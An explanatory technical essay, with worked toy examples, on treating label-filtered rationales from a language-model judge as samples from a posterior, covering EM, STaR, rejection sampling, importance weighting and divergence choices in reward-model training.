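# Filtering a language model's own rationales by label agreement, read as approximate posterior inference

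## What is inferred when a model explains someone else's judgement?

Developers train chatbots partly on human judgements. An annotator reads a question and two candidate answers and marks the better one. The developer uses many thousands of these marks to fit a *reward model*, which predicts which answer people will prefer, and then tunes the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The annotators' data usually include their choices but not their reasons.

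In an invented example, a user asks how many moons Mars has. Response A reads, "Mars has two moons, Phobos and Deimos, which Asaph Hall discovered in 1877." Response B reads, "Thank you for asking! Mars has one moon, Phobos." The annotator picks A and gives no reason. She may have picked it because it is correct, because she prefers longer answers, or because she dislikes being thanked by software, and her label would be the same in each case.

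When an annotator chooses response A over response B without giving a reason, a language model can supply one. Prompted to compare the two responses, the model writes a paragraph that ends with a verdict, and when the verdict is A, the paragraph at least reaches the annotator's conclusion. If we run the prompt a hundred times and keep the paragraphs that end in A, we get a set of candidate explanations for her choice. Statisticians would call this set a sample from a posterior distribution, under conditions that must be stated with some care, and it takes more care to say what the distribution is over.

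### Judges that write before they decide

The older kind of reward model reads a question and a response and outputs a numerical score. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the logistic function converts the difference between two responses' scores into the probability that people prefer one to the other. A *generative reward model* is a language model that writes its judgement as text, typically a rationale followed by a verdict on which response is better.

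Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) trained an early generative reward model and printed some of its output in *Generative Reward Models*. In one example, the user asks for the names of two animal species that live in the ocean. One response is "Dolphin and shark"; the other lists sharks, whales and dolphins. The trained judge chose the short answer because the user had asked for two species and the other response named three. The same base model, without the training, called the longer list more comprehensive and possibly more helpful, and a person could have reasoned either way.

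A number would be enough to tune a chatbot, but builders also want a written rationale, partly for accuracy. When Mahan and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that was not trained as a judge give a bare verdict, it matched 52.25% of the held-out labels in UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, which is close to chance. With reasoning first and a majority vote over 32 samples, it matched 67.75%. Some of that gain may come from the vote, and a conventional scalar model trained on the same kind of data still did better, at about 73 to 74%. Their stronger evidence is that trained generative judges did much better than scalar ones on tasks unlike the training data. *ConsistRM* (2026), a later paper on self-training for such judges, likewise attributes their appeal to generalisation and interpretability.

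In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) hold that explicit critiques can make a reward easier to interpret and may make it more robust, but slow down judging. They also describe judges that list criteria before scoring, which they consider useful mainly for making implicit standards explicit. Interpretability is the more delicate of the two benefits, because it is unclear whose standards these are. A developer who reads "A is better because it gets the number of moons right" will be tempted to treat it as information about the annotator.

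The direct way to train a generative judge is to raise both the probability of the rationale given the case and the probability of the label given the case and the rationale. The first requires a written rationale, which the training data seldom contain, and people who write good ones are expensive. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM-R²*, had about 40,500 examples with rationales and a million with only labels. They trained a model on the smaller set to write a justification for whatever label it was shown, then used it to write rationales for the million. Others skip the small set and filter the judge's own output. In both cases a machine writes the rationales, and a human label, or a substitute for one, determines which ones are kept.

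### Case, label, rationale

The case, *x*, consists of the question, the two responses and any instructions to the judge. The label, *y*, is the recorded judgement, which may be a preference, a score or the answer to a problem. The rationale, *z*, is a text that gives reasons for a verdict before reaching one. The dataset contains *x* and *y* but not *z*, so *z* is a *latent*, or unobserved, variable. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) set out this scheme for reasoning problems with known answers in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, and Lee, Kveton and colleagues (2026) applied it to human quality scores in *Learning to Reason in LLMs by Expectation Maximization*.

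Three probabilities do the work. The *prior* over rationales, *p*(*z*|*x*), is how likely the current model is to write *z* when it sees only the case. The *likelihood*, *p*(*y*|*z*,*x*), is how likely the label is once that rationale is on the page. The *posterior*, *p*(*z*|*x*,*y*), is the model's distribution over rationales once the label is known, and Bayes' rule assembles it from the other two:

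$$p(z\mid x,y)=\frac{p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid z,x)}{\sum_{z'}p(z'\mid x)\,p(y\mid z',x)}$$

The denominator sums over every text the model could write. It equals *p*(*y*|*x*), the total probability that the model arrives at the label.

For the moons of Mars, suppose that the model has only four things to write. With probability 0.30 it writes that A is accurate, and gives the verdict A. With probability 0.20 it writes that A is longer, again with verdict A. With probability 0.40 it writes that B is more polite and chooses B. In the remaining 0.10 of cases it writes no reason at all and picks A half the time. (Actual rationales in the experiments of Lee and colleagues ran to something like 120 words, so the true list of possible texts is beyond counting. Each line of the toy list stands for a great many paraphrases.)

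An empty rationale does not determine the verdict. We can fix this by counting the verdict as the last line of the rationale, as Phan and colleagues do when they read a model's answer as "(a)" if its text ends with "The answer is (a)". The empty rationale then becomes two texts, one for each verdict, and the likelihood of any text is either 1 or 0.

| Rationale | Last line | Prior probability | Agrees with label A? |
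|---|---|---|---|
| "A is accurate" | A | 0.30 | yes |
| "A is longer" | A | 0.20 | yes |
| "B is more polite" | B | 0.40 | no |
| (empty) | A | 0.05 | yes |
| (empty) | B | 0.05 | no |

The right-hand column shows *label agreement*, which is whether a rationale's verdict equals the recorded label. Conditioning on the label A removes the two rows marked "no" and leaves the other rows in the same proportions to each other.

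Phan and colleagues defend the yes-or-no likelihood because a good rationale should leave no doubt about the answer. That is reasonable for arithmetic. For preferences, it is a stricter standard than people apply to themselves, since someone can find A more accurate and B kinder and still hesitate. Their method also allows likelihoods between 0 and 1. The yes-or-no convention is harmless as a way to record whether an answer matches the label, but it checks only the final line. When the label is A, a paragraph that argues for B throughout and then ends in A will pass.

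### The model's posterior and the annotator's criterion

Applied to the table, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each text the model might write about this case, given that the text ends in A. Most people instead want to use the data to learn the annotator's *criterion*, the standard she applied when she chose A, such as accuracy or length. A rationale that ends in A may state her criterion, or it may state something else and reach the same verdict.

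The two questions are easy to confuse because "the reason for the label" fits both. A small change to the table shows that they can have different answers. Suppose a second model puts 0.20 on "A is accurate" and 0.30 on "A is longer", with everything else as before. The two models choose A equally often, so they match the annotator equally well. Given the label A, the first model's posterior favours accuracy and the second's favours length. Each posterior is exactly right about its own model, but at most one can be right about the annotator.

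Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) prove in *Judging the Justification* that if a judge is rewarded whenever its verdict equals the label, its expected reward depends only on *p*(*y*|*x*), the total probability of the label across all rationales. Two judges with the same total receive the same expected reward, even if they distribute their rationales differently. Training on verdicts alone therefore does not directly constrain which reasons accompany them.

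In principle, one could apply Bayes' rule to the annotator instead, but this would require different inputs. One would need to know how often annotators like her judge answers to such questions by accuracy, length or politeness, and how often a person who uses each criterion would choose A. The 0.30 in the table is the rate at which a language model writes a certain kind of paragraph, which depends on its training text and the wording of the prompt. It doesn't estimate how often annotators use a criterion. Suppose that people who write about answers to factual questions like to cite accuracy because it sounds respectable, while annotators in a hurry mostly go by length. The model's posterior will then put too much weight on accuracy, and a better sampler won't correct this because it only approximates the same posterior more closely.

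Annotators may also have no clear criterion for the model to infer. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) remark in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* that the reason for a preference is "generally not known—perhaps even to the assessors themselves". In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue from survey research that annotators sometimes have no preference and answer only because the task requires it, and at other times form one on the spot from whatever stands out. Even annotators with stable criteria can use the same word differently, since "helpful" may mean informative to one, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues do expect stable preferences where one response is clearly better, which is probably true of the Mars pair but probably not of two replies to someone whose friend has just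 died.

### Expectation-maximisation

The filters that keep label-matching rationales mostly sit inside a training loop, and the usual theory of that loop is *expectation-maximisation* (EM), a general way of fitting a model when part of the data is missing. Do and Batzoglou (2008), in *What is the expectation maximization algorithm?*, introduce it with two coins of unknown bias. Someone repeatedly picks a coin, tosses it several times and records the results, but not which coin it was. If we knew which coin produced each run of tosses, we could estimate the biases by counting heads, and if we knew the biases, we could work out which coin probably produced each run. EM starts with a guess at the biases and then alternates between two steps. The expectation step (E-step) uses the current biases to compute the probability that each coin produced each run. The maximisation step (M-step) re-estimates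 the biases by counting heads, with each run divided between the coins according to those probabilities. No round makes the observed tosses less probable under the model, but the procedure can settle on an answer that is better than those close to it and still not the best overall.

For rationales, the missing entry is *z* and the biases become the weights of the language model. The E-step computes the posterior over rationales for each labelled case under the current model. The M-step refits the model to make those rationales and labels more probable. Lee and colleagues point out that neither step can be done exactly with a language model, because the E-step requires an average over all possible texts and the M-step has no closed-form solution. Practitioners therefore draw a few rationales per case and fine-tune on them with ordinary gradient steps. The loop is meant to raise the probability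 of the labels.

The coin analogy fails in one respect that matters for human labels. Someone held one coin or the other, so the E-step is a guess about a fact. The annotator wrote no rationale, so there is no original *z* to recover, only a criterion that some *z* might describe. Phan and colleagues had little reason to worry about this because they worked on school mathematics and reasoning puzzles, where any sound derivation will do. Lee and colleagues draw the same diagram, *x* → *z* → *y*, but their *y* is a human's score for helpfulness or coherence. Their *z* is a text that makes the model more likely to predict that score, not a record of the annotator's reasoning, although the diagram can be read that way.

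The result depends on how the rationales are sampled, and there are three families of method. Rejection sampling draws rationales from the prior, without showing the model the label, and keeps those whose verdict matches the label. Hinted sampling shows the model the label before it writes. STaR (the "self-taught reasoner" of Eric Zelikman and colleagues, 2022) does this as a fallback, called *rationalisation*, when an unaided attempt ends in the wrong verdict. Markov chain EM stores one rationale per case and replaces it each time a new, unaided draw agrees with the label, so a hard case keeps its old rationale until a new draw agrees.

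## Why does keeping label-matching rationales amount to sampling from a posterior?

Suppose a developer applies rejection sampling to the Mars example by running the judge's prompt until a text ends in A. That text is an exact draw from the posterior over rationales.

Let *c*(*z*,*y*) equal 1 when the last line of rationale *z* agrees with the label *y*, and 0 when it does not. One run of the prompt produces *z* with probability *p*(*z*|*x*), so it produces *z* and passes the check with probability *p*(*z*|*x*) *c*(*z*,*y*). Adding this up over every text the model could write gives the probability that a run passes at all, which is *p*(*y*|*x*). The runs are independent, so the failures before a success have no bearing on which text succeeds. The probability that the kept text is *z* is therefore the first quantity divided by the second:

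$$P(z\mid\text{kept})=\frac{p(z\mid x)\,c(z,y)}{\sum_{z'}p(z'\mid x)\,c(z',y)}=p(z\mid x,y)$$

Independence also settles the cost. Each run succeeds with probability *p*(*y*|*x*), so a kept rationale takes 1/*p*(*y*|*x*) runs on average.

In the Mars example, about 55 runs in 100 end in A: 30 that cite accuracy, 20 that cite length and 5 that give no reason. Dividing each count by 55 gives the posterior.

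| Rationale | Last line | Prior | Posterior given label A |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A is accurate" | A | 0.30 | 0.545 |
| "A is longer" | A | 0.20 | 0.364 |
| "B is more polite" | B | 0.40 | 0 |
| (empty) | A | 0.05 | 0.091 |
| (empty) | B | 0.05 | 0 |

The cost is 1/0.55, or about 1.8 runs per kept rationale.

The kept rationales are exact draws from the model's posterior, whatever the annotator's criterion was. If she cared only about length, the procedure would still return "A is accurate" 54.5% of the time, and almost two thirds of the kept texts would give the wrong criterion or none.

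The proof requires that the texts be sampled from the model's own distribution. Language models have a temperature setting that sharpens or flattens their word probabilities, and only a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. Phan and colleagues sample at that temperature by default. STaR instead uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word, so repeating a prompt produces the same rationale and the same pass or fail. According to Phan and colleagues, STaR's designers chose greedy decoding to reduce the risk of right answers with bad rationales. That is a sensible aim, but greedy decoding does not sample from the posterior.

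Filtering still samples from the posterior when a rationale leaves the verdict open, provided that the model samples the verdict too. The filter then keeps the rationale with probability *p*(*y*|*z*,*x*), the likelihood factor in Bayes' rule.

Filtering by preference labels also takes little compute, because there are only two labels and even a judge that guessed at random would match half the time. Phan and colleagues warn that where many outputs would be reasonable, as with a summary of a long text, the chance of reproducing the recorded one may fall exponentially with the size of the output space. With only two labels, though, the filter is also weak, because a rationale can lead to the recorded label by chance.

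### Why fine-tuning on the kept rationales raises the probability of the label

Developers usually want the sample so that they can fine-tune the judge on it, and an identity explains why this works.

A gradient, written ∇, lists for every weight in the model how fast some quantity grows when that weight increases. Fine-tuning on a text *z* means moving the weights a little way along ∇ log *p*(*z*|*x*), which makes the text more probable. What we would like to raise is log *p*(*y*|*x*), the log-probability of the human label summed over all rationales. Since ∇*p* = *p* ∇ log *p*, its gradient is

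$$\nabla\log p(y\mid x)=\frac{\sum_z c(z,y)\,\nabla p(z\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)}=\sum_z\frac{p(z\mid x)\,c(z,y)}{p(y\mid x)}\,\nabla\log p(z\mid x)=\sum_z p(z\mid x,y)\,\nabla\log p(z\mid x)$$

The fraction in the middle is the posterior again. So the direction that raises the label's log-probability is the posterior average of the directions that raise the individual rationales, and a developer who can sample from the posterior can estimate that direction by fine-tuning on the samples. Phan and colleagues start from this identity. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, turn it into a method of running the model until it has produced a chosen number of correct responses, then averaging their gradients. The result is an unbiased estimate, meaning it is right on average.

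We can compute the whole gradient for the toy judge if we give each row of the table its own adjustable score and turn the scores into probabilities with a softmax (exponentiate the scores, then divide by their total). The gradient for each score is then the posterior minus the prior. It is +0.245 for "A is accurate", +0.164 for "A is longer", +0.041 for the empty text that ends in A, −0.40 for "B is more polite" and −0.05 for the other empty text. Training on "A is longer" in 36% of updates also makes the label more probable, so it is not a flaw in the procedure.

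In EM, the M-step maximises the average of log *p*(*z*|*x*) under the posterior from the E-step. At the starting weights, the gradient of this average is the right-hand side of the identity, so the first gradient update of the M-step is also a step of ordinary gradient ascent on the log-probability of the label. Fine-tuning on kept rationales uses samples to approximate both the M-step and this gradient ascent.

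If the toy judge completes the M-step, it fits the posterior perfectly. It then always picks A, and it cites accuracy, length or no reason in the ratio 6:4:1, as it did before among the texts that ended in A. The label's probability rises from 0.55 to 1, but the odds of citing accuracy rather than length stay the same, because a single label cannot shift the odds between two rationales that both match it. A real network shares its weights across thousands of cases, so a habit of reasoning that often agrees with the labels can become more likely relative to one that agrees less often.

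### Filtered EM

Lee and colleagues (December 2025, revised January 2026) build a general training loop on this reasoning and call it *filtered EM*. They replace the full maximisation in the textbook M-step with one gradient step. Any rationale drawn from the true posterior comes with the recorded label, so multiplying the update by a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch changes nothing as long as the draws come from that posterior. They then allow draws from any proposal distribution *q* that a developer can run in practice, and the previously redundant reward now filters out rationales that don't lead to the recorded label.

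In each round, the latest model writes one rationale and verdict per case. The developer discards those whose verdict doesn't match the label, fine-tunes on the rest and starts the next round with the new model. Lee and colleagues ran five rounds on 2,000 training cases. They want *q* to match the label often, so that few samples are discarded, and to produce rationales good enough to help the model predict the label when it sees only the case.

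However, the rationales that match the label follow the posterior only if *q* gives them the same relative probabilities as the prior does. The prior meets this condition, but a hinted proposal generally does not.

Even with the prior as the proposal, there is a catch when the model gets one run per case. A run that misses contributes nothing, so the average update is

$$\sum_z p(z\mid x)\,c(z,y)\,\nabla\log p(z\mid x)=p(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log p(y\mid x)=\nabla p(y\mid x)$$

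For each case, the expected update points in the same direction as the gradient of the log-likelihood, but its length is scaled by *p*(*y*|*x*). The loop therefore maximises expected accuracy, the probability of the label, rather than log-likelihood. A lemma in Lee and colleagues supports this reading. It shows that their filtered objective is, up to a constant, a lower bound on the expected reward, and if the reward is 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise, the expected reward is the model's probability of giving the label. So the first round of "filtered EM" with one unaided draw per case is, in expectation, plain reinforcement learning on accuracy. Lee and colleagues say that they have not formally analysed the algorithm as a whole.

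They place several published methods inside the scheme, including ReST-EM (Singh and colleagues, 2024). By their account, ReST-EM defines the latent variable differently. It treats the whole output (rationale and answer together) as latent, adds a binary variable that records whether the output is successful, and maximises the probability of success. Its E-step samples from the model given only the question and filters the results, which in filtered EM is rejection sampling with the prior as *q*. When success means that the verdict equals the recorded label, the two formulations condition on the same event and have the same posterior. The success variable is more general, since success could also mean that a program passes its tests.

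### When the number of runs is limited

Rerunning the prompt until the output matches the label samples from the posterior exactly, but the number of runs needed is unpredictable. If the model reaches the label with probability 0.05, it needs 20 runs on average, and about one such case in a hundred needs more than 90. Judges can start out that weak. Before training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model used by Lee and colleagues matched the human coherence score on only about 5% of summaries.

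Developers therefore set a budget. In the version that Lee and colleagues describe, the model gets up to *M* runs, and the sampler returns the first match. If there is none, it returns the last miss, which the filter then discards. Writing *p* for the chance that one run matches, the case reaches the training set with probability

$$1-(1-p)^M$$

If the model samples four rationales per case, an easy case with *p* = 0.8 has a 0.998 probability of getting at least one that matches the label, compared with 0.185 for a hard case with *p* = 0.05. After one pass, the filtered data therefore includes nearly all the easy cases but omits more than four fifths of the hard ones.

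The four-run budget distorts the mix of cases but not the distribution of rationales within a case. If at least one run matches, the first match still follows the posterior exactly, because running out of attempts doesn't depend on which matching rationale would have come next. *ANCORA* (2026), a paper on self-play training for reasoning, gives the corresponding result for gradients. The average over the successful samples is unbiased given at least one success, and without that condition it is too small by the factor 1 − (1 − *p*)^*M*.

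We can also ask which objective a budget of *M* runs does optimise. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, answer this by expanding the logarithm:

$$\log p=-\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

Here (1 − *p*)^*k* is the probability that all *k* runs fail to match the label. They prove that if the model makes *M* runs and averages the gradients over only the runs that match, the expected update is the gradient of this sum cut off after *M* terms. With one run, only the first term remains, −(1 − *p*), which has the same gradient as accuracy. More runs add more terms, and the full logarithm needs infinitely many. Extra runs therefore change the training objective as well as reducing noise.

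Davis and Recht reached an equivalent formula a few months earlier. For a case that the model never gets right, the log-likelihood loss is infinite, whereas the truncated sum for four runs is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 2.08. A judge trained with few runs per case can therefore leave a case unsolved and incur only a modest, fixed loss.

When *p* is exactly zero, the denominator in Bayes' rule is zero, so there is no posterior to sample from. Phan and colleagues leave out a case while they have no agreeing rationale for it. More generally, Davis and Recht argue that no refinement of the algorithm will help if neither the base model nor the engineer can produce correct answers. A true zero is unlikely with two-way preferences, but if a judge almost never awards a 1 on a seven-point scale, *p* will be close to zero for the summaries that annotators liked least.

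Another error remains however large the sampling budget is. The posterior depends on the model's weights, so once the weights are updated, rationales sampled earlier come from a slightly outdated posterior. The gap stays small if training takes one small step on each sample, but it can grow over the many steps that fine-tuning usually takes on the same kept set.

### How much should a hard case count?

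In 2023, Phan and colleagues criticised STaR for how it handles hard cases. STaR's derivation treats the method as an approximate way to maximise expected accuracy, whose gradient is *p* ∇ log *p*, where *p* is how often the model already gets a case right. Each case is therefore weighted by *p*. A case with *p* = 0.8 has 16 times the weight of one with *p* = 0.05, and the model may "give up" on questions that it cannot yet solve. Under log-likelihood, both cases have a weight of 1. The blog post *What objective is STaR optimizing?* also lists the missing logarithm as the first difference between STaR's objective and the usual bound on the log-likelihood.

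*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) finds the same weighting by accuracy in rejection-sampling fine-tuning and in reinforcement learning with yes-or-no rewards. The paper describes the bias towards easier questions as previously unnoticed, although Phan and colleagues made much the same point about STaR two years earlier.

How strongly a sampler favours easy cases depends on how the developer combines several matches for one case. If the model makes four runs on every case and all the matches go into one pool for fine-tuning, the easy case supplies 3.2 rationales on average and the hard one 0.2. That ratio is 16 to 1 again, and it would be the same with four hundred runs. If the developer instead keeps one match per case, or averages over the matches within each case, the ratio falls to 5.4 to 1 at four runs and keeps falling with more runs. Tajwar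 and colleagues describe this as the difference between dividing by the number of samples and dividing by the number of successes.

The table applies their weight formulas to the two cases. It includes GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm widely used for reasoning models. GRPO divides each update by the standard deviation of the rewards. Each weight multiplies the ∇ log *p* of its own case.

| Training rule | Weight at *p* = 0.8 | Weight at *p* = 0.05 | Ratio |
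|---|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy, or all matches pooled | 0.80 | 0.05 | 16 |
| GRPO (idealised) | 2.00 | 0.23 | 8.7 |
| One match per case, budget of 4 | 0.998 | 0.185 | 5.4 |
| One match per case, budget of 16 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| Log-likelihood (run until a match) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Some papers describe the last row as favouring hard cases and others as treating all cases alike. Both descriptions are correct because they measure the weight against different gradients. Log-likelihood multiplies each case's gradient of accuracy, ∇*p*, by 1/*p*, which gives more weight to inputs on which success is rare, as in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The weight is constant when measured against ∇ log *p*.

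Tajwar and colleagues think the logarithm is worth the extra runs. In an image-classification test where they could also compute the exact log-likelihood, their sampled version tracked it closely when they used many runs, while training on accuracy made little progress when initial accuracy was low. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any rescaling of *p* to *p* itself. For a single question, every increasing function of *p* has its maximum in the same place. For many questions, a flexible enough model reaches the same optimum under all of them, with every answer correct, so the choice affects only how training gets there. They compare it to choosing between two standard loss functions for classifiers, where experience has shown that the better choice depends on the task.

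That argument is strongest when training runs to convergence. A judge trained for five rounds at a small learning rate never gets near the common optimum, so the path it takes matters a good deal. Davis and Recht also note that the logarithm has a natural reading as maximum likelihood only when a question has a single correct answer, which favours it for preference data in particular. Mathematics questions often have many correct strings, but each preference case has exactly one recorded label. However, log-likelihood treats every label as correct. A case with *p* = 0.05 gets full weight whether *p* is low because the case calls for judgement that the model lacks or because the annotator clicked on the wrong response.

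### The filtered distribution as a target

So far, we have used the filter to estimate a gradient. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the filtered distribution as the training target. The method starts with a base model's output distribution, removes every output that a checker rejects, keeps the relative probabilities of the rest, and trains a model to imitate the result. For a judge whose checker is label agreement, this target is the base model's posterior over rationales given the label, and the normalising constant that the method must estimate is the acceptance rate, *p*(*y*|*x*).

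They chose the filtered distribution because, among all distributions that always pass the check, it is the only one that minimizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. In the Mars example, this divergence is log(1/0.55), or about 0.60. It would be 1.20 for a judge that always wrote "A is accurate" and 1.61 for one that always wrote "A is longer".

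Reinforcement learning towards correct answers has nearly the same target. Developers often add a penalty for departing from the base model, and Kruszewski and colleagues show that as the penalty shrinks, the ideal solution approaches the filtered distribution. In practice, training tends to end up elsewhere, which they attribute to the direction in which it measures divergence. The KL divergence is not symmetric. *Forward* KL is large when the trained model omits outputs that the target contains. *Reverse* KL, which penalised reinforcement learning minimises, is large when the model produces outputs that the target excludes, but omissions raise it much less. A judge that always writes "A is accurate" has a reverse divergence of only 0.61 from the Mars posterior, but its forward divergence is infinite because it never mentions length. With no penalty, this one-reason judge gets the same full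 reward as one that keeps the 6 : 4 : 1 mixture.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning minimises the forward divergence to the filtered distribution when a developer draws a fixed set of outputs from the base model, filters them and fits a new model to those that remain. This is one round of the loop that Lee and colleagues describe, with the fit run to completion. Their later rounds draw from the updated model, so the proportions of the rationales are no longer fixed. In the toy gradient, the score for "A is accurate" rose by 0.245 and the score for "A is longer" by 0.164, so a single step of size 1 moves the odds between them from 1.50 to about 1.63. Repeated steps with fresh draws push the odds further, even though every draw is exact for the current model.

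Kruszewski and colleagues tested their approach on formal proofs in Lean, a language where a program can fully check a proof. They trained a 7-billion-parameter prover on about 10,000 solvable problems and held out 200. Their method has a parameter, α, that ranges from forward KL near 0 to reverse KL near 1. They measured precision as the chance that one attempt succeeds and coverage as the chance that at least one of 256 attempts does.

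GRPO without a penalty greatly raised precision, but the base model solved more problems once each had about 16 attempts per problem. At α = 0.25, the new method had the best coverage of the methods tested and was still considerably more precise than the base model. Close to α = 1, it matched the reinforcement learning methods on precision. GRPO and the high-α model made many problems of medium difficulty easy, but they could no longer solve a number of hard ones that the base model sometimes solved. At α = 0.25, the model lost only three such problems. On one problem examined closely, GRPO produced 16 identical proofs.

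This is good evidence that a model trained toward an exact target may not reproduce it faithfully, and that the choice of divergence affects what is lost. Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence comes from one task and one base model. At low α, their training was also unstable until they capped the largest updates.

The case for keeping every text that passes the filter is also stronger for Lean proofs than for the rationales of a model that judges chatbot answers. The Lean checker verifies the whole proof, so every proof it accepts is valid, however much the proofs vary. Label agreement checks only the line that gives the label, so a rationale can pass with a bad reason or none. In the Mars case, the target distribution keeps the remark about length and the 9% of texts that give no reason, along with the remark about accuracy. That mixture is no use to a developer who wants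 a judge with good reasons, but someone who wants to see which reasons are compatible with the annotator's choice under the model should prefer it to the collapsed version, which keeps only accuracy and hides the other reasons.

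## What changes when the model is shown the label first?

Rejection sampling is exact, but it is slow on hard cases, and a case whose label the model never matches adds nothing to the training set. One shortcut is to put the label in the prompt and ask for a rationale that leads to it. STaR, the best-known method of this kind, does this only after the model has failed without seeing the label.

### STaR step by step

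Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, started with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, and a set of questions with known answers. They put about ten worked examples in each prompt. One round goes like this:

1. The model writes one rationale and one answer per question, with greedy decoding.
2. The developer keeps the rationales whose answer matches the recorded one.
3. For each question that the model got wrong, the developer adds the answer to the prompt and runs the model again. In the multiple-choice version, the hint is the word "CORRECT" next to the right option.
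4. The developer checks the new answers and keeps the rationales that match.
5. The developer removes the hint from the stored prompts, so that the model appears to have written every rationale unaided.
6. The developer fine-tunes the original GPT-J on everything kept. The resulting model writes the rationales for the next round.

The rounds continue until accuracy stops improving. Steps 3 and 4 are the rationalisation fallback. Mahan and colleagues describe the same loop, without the fallback, as background to their generative reward models.

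To run STaR on the Mars example, suppose that when the prompt contains the label A, the toy judge always gives the verdict A, citing accuracy with probability 0.60, length with probability 0.10 and no reason with probability 0.30. We treat each line of the toy list as a single choice, so greedy decoding picks the most probable line. Without the hint, that line is "B is more polite", at 0.40, so the first attempt always fails, although 55% of sampled runs would match the label. The second attempt, which includes the hint and is also greedy, always produces "A is accurate", so the remark about length never gets into the training set.

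Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that greedy decoding may bias which rationales the method explores, and accept this in exchange for lower variance. They also tried sampling at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 instead of using hints, but the resulting models performed worse. More samples reached the right answer through bad reasoning, and in arithmetic the written working became nonsense. Giving up diversity therefore had some benefit. Preference labels are binary, and Zelikman and colleagues warn that binary decisions yield many poor rationales because a guess is often right. They leave open how to filter these out.

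Reusing old rationales narrows the data further. Each round takes many gradient steps on the same kept set (40 steps in the first round of most experiments, and 20% more in each later round), so the model trains repeatedly on one rationale per case where new samples might have supplied others. From the second round on, the previous round's model writes the rationales, but training restarts from the original GPT-J, which is meant to prevent overfitting. The restart doesn't bring back rationales that the previous round's model has stopped writing.

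### The mixture behind the kept rationales

The bias is easier to see if we set greedy decoding aside and let both attempts sample at a temperature of 1. Write *q*(*z*|*x*,*y*) for the hinted proposal, and assume that it always passes the check. The first attempt succeeds with probability *p*(*y*|*x*) and then yields an exact posterior draw. Otherwise the kept text comes from the hint:

$$q_{\text{STaR}}(z\mid x,y)=p(y\mid x)\,p(z\mid x,y)+\bigl(1-p(y\mid x)\bigr)\,q(z\mid x,y)$$

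| Rationale ending in A | Posterior | Hinted proposal | STaR, sampled | STaR, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A is accurate" | 0.545 | 0.60 | 0.570 | 1 |
| "A is longer" | 0.364 | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0 |
| (empty) | 0.091 | 0.30 | 0.185 | 0 |

The hint's share of the mixture is 45% here, but 95% for a case where the model matches the label one time in twenty, so the rationales for the hardest cases are almost all hinted. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-way multiple-choice questions, the final STaR model trained on unaided rationales for 78.2% of the questions and hinted ones for another 8.5%, so about one kept rationale in ten was hinted. Hinted rationales may still affect training disproportionately. Zelikman and colleagues point out that unaided greedy outputs are already the most probable under the model, so they give a weaker gradient, at least in the first round.

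Justin Chiu's blog post *What objective is STaR optimizing?* relates this mixture to the *evidence lower bound*, a standard tool for models with hidden variables. For any proposal *q*,

$$\log p(y\mid x)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\log p(y\mid x,z)\bigr]-\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(z\mid x,y)\,\|\,p(z\mid x)\bigr)$$

The first term rewards rationales that make the label likely, and the second penalises rationales the model would rarely write unaided. The two sides differ by the KL divergence from *q* to the posterior, so the bound is tight only when *q* is the posterior. In the Mars example, every hinted text ends in A, so the first term is zero. The penalty is 0.88, which makes the bound −0.88, while the true value is log 0.55, or −0.60.

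Chiu reads STaR as roughly optimising this bound, with the mixture as *q*. One caveat is that STaR's objective has no logarithm, and another concerns rationales that leave the verdict open. The empty rationale gives A half the time, so it should contribute log 0.5, or −0.69. But STaR samples a verdict first and scores the result. If we take the logarithm of that score, half the samples contribute log 0, or minus infinity, which makes the bound useless. Without the logarithm there is no infinity, but the objective is no longer this bound.

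STaR filters rationales by a sampled verdict instead of weighting them by *p*(*y*|*x*,*z*). Filtering and weighting agree on average for unaided attempts, but not for hinted ones, because the label is still in the prompt when the model picks its verdict.

STaR also does not adjust *q* to tighten the bound. Chiu suggests that using hints only after a failure helps keep the rationales easy for the unaided model to learn, as the KL penalty would if *q* were trained on the bound.

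### The missing importance weight

Zelikman and colleagues describe rationalisation as sampling from a proposal distribution, and suggest it could be framed as an off-policy estimate of their objective. Their algorithm doesn't include an importance weight, the usual correction for sampling from the wrong distribution. For a hinted rationale that ends in the right verdict, this weight is the probability of generating it without the hint divided by the probability of generating it with the hint.

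| Rationale ending in A | Prior | Hinted proposal | Weight | Proposal × weight | Divided by 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A is accurate" | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.545 |
| "A is longer" | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.364 |
| (empty) | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.167 | 0.05 | 0.091 |

The last column is the posterior. The average weight, 0.55, is the probability that the judge picks A unaided, so the weights also show how hard the case was.

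The empty rationale's weight of 0.167 is the product of two corrections for the hint. The hint triples the probability that the judge gives an empty rationale, from 0.10 to 0.30, which requires a factor of 1/3. It also raises the probability of verdict A after an empty rationale from 0.5 to 1, which requires a factor of 1/2.

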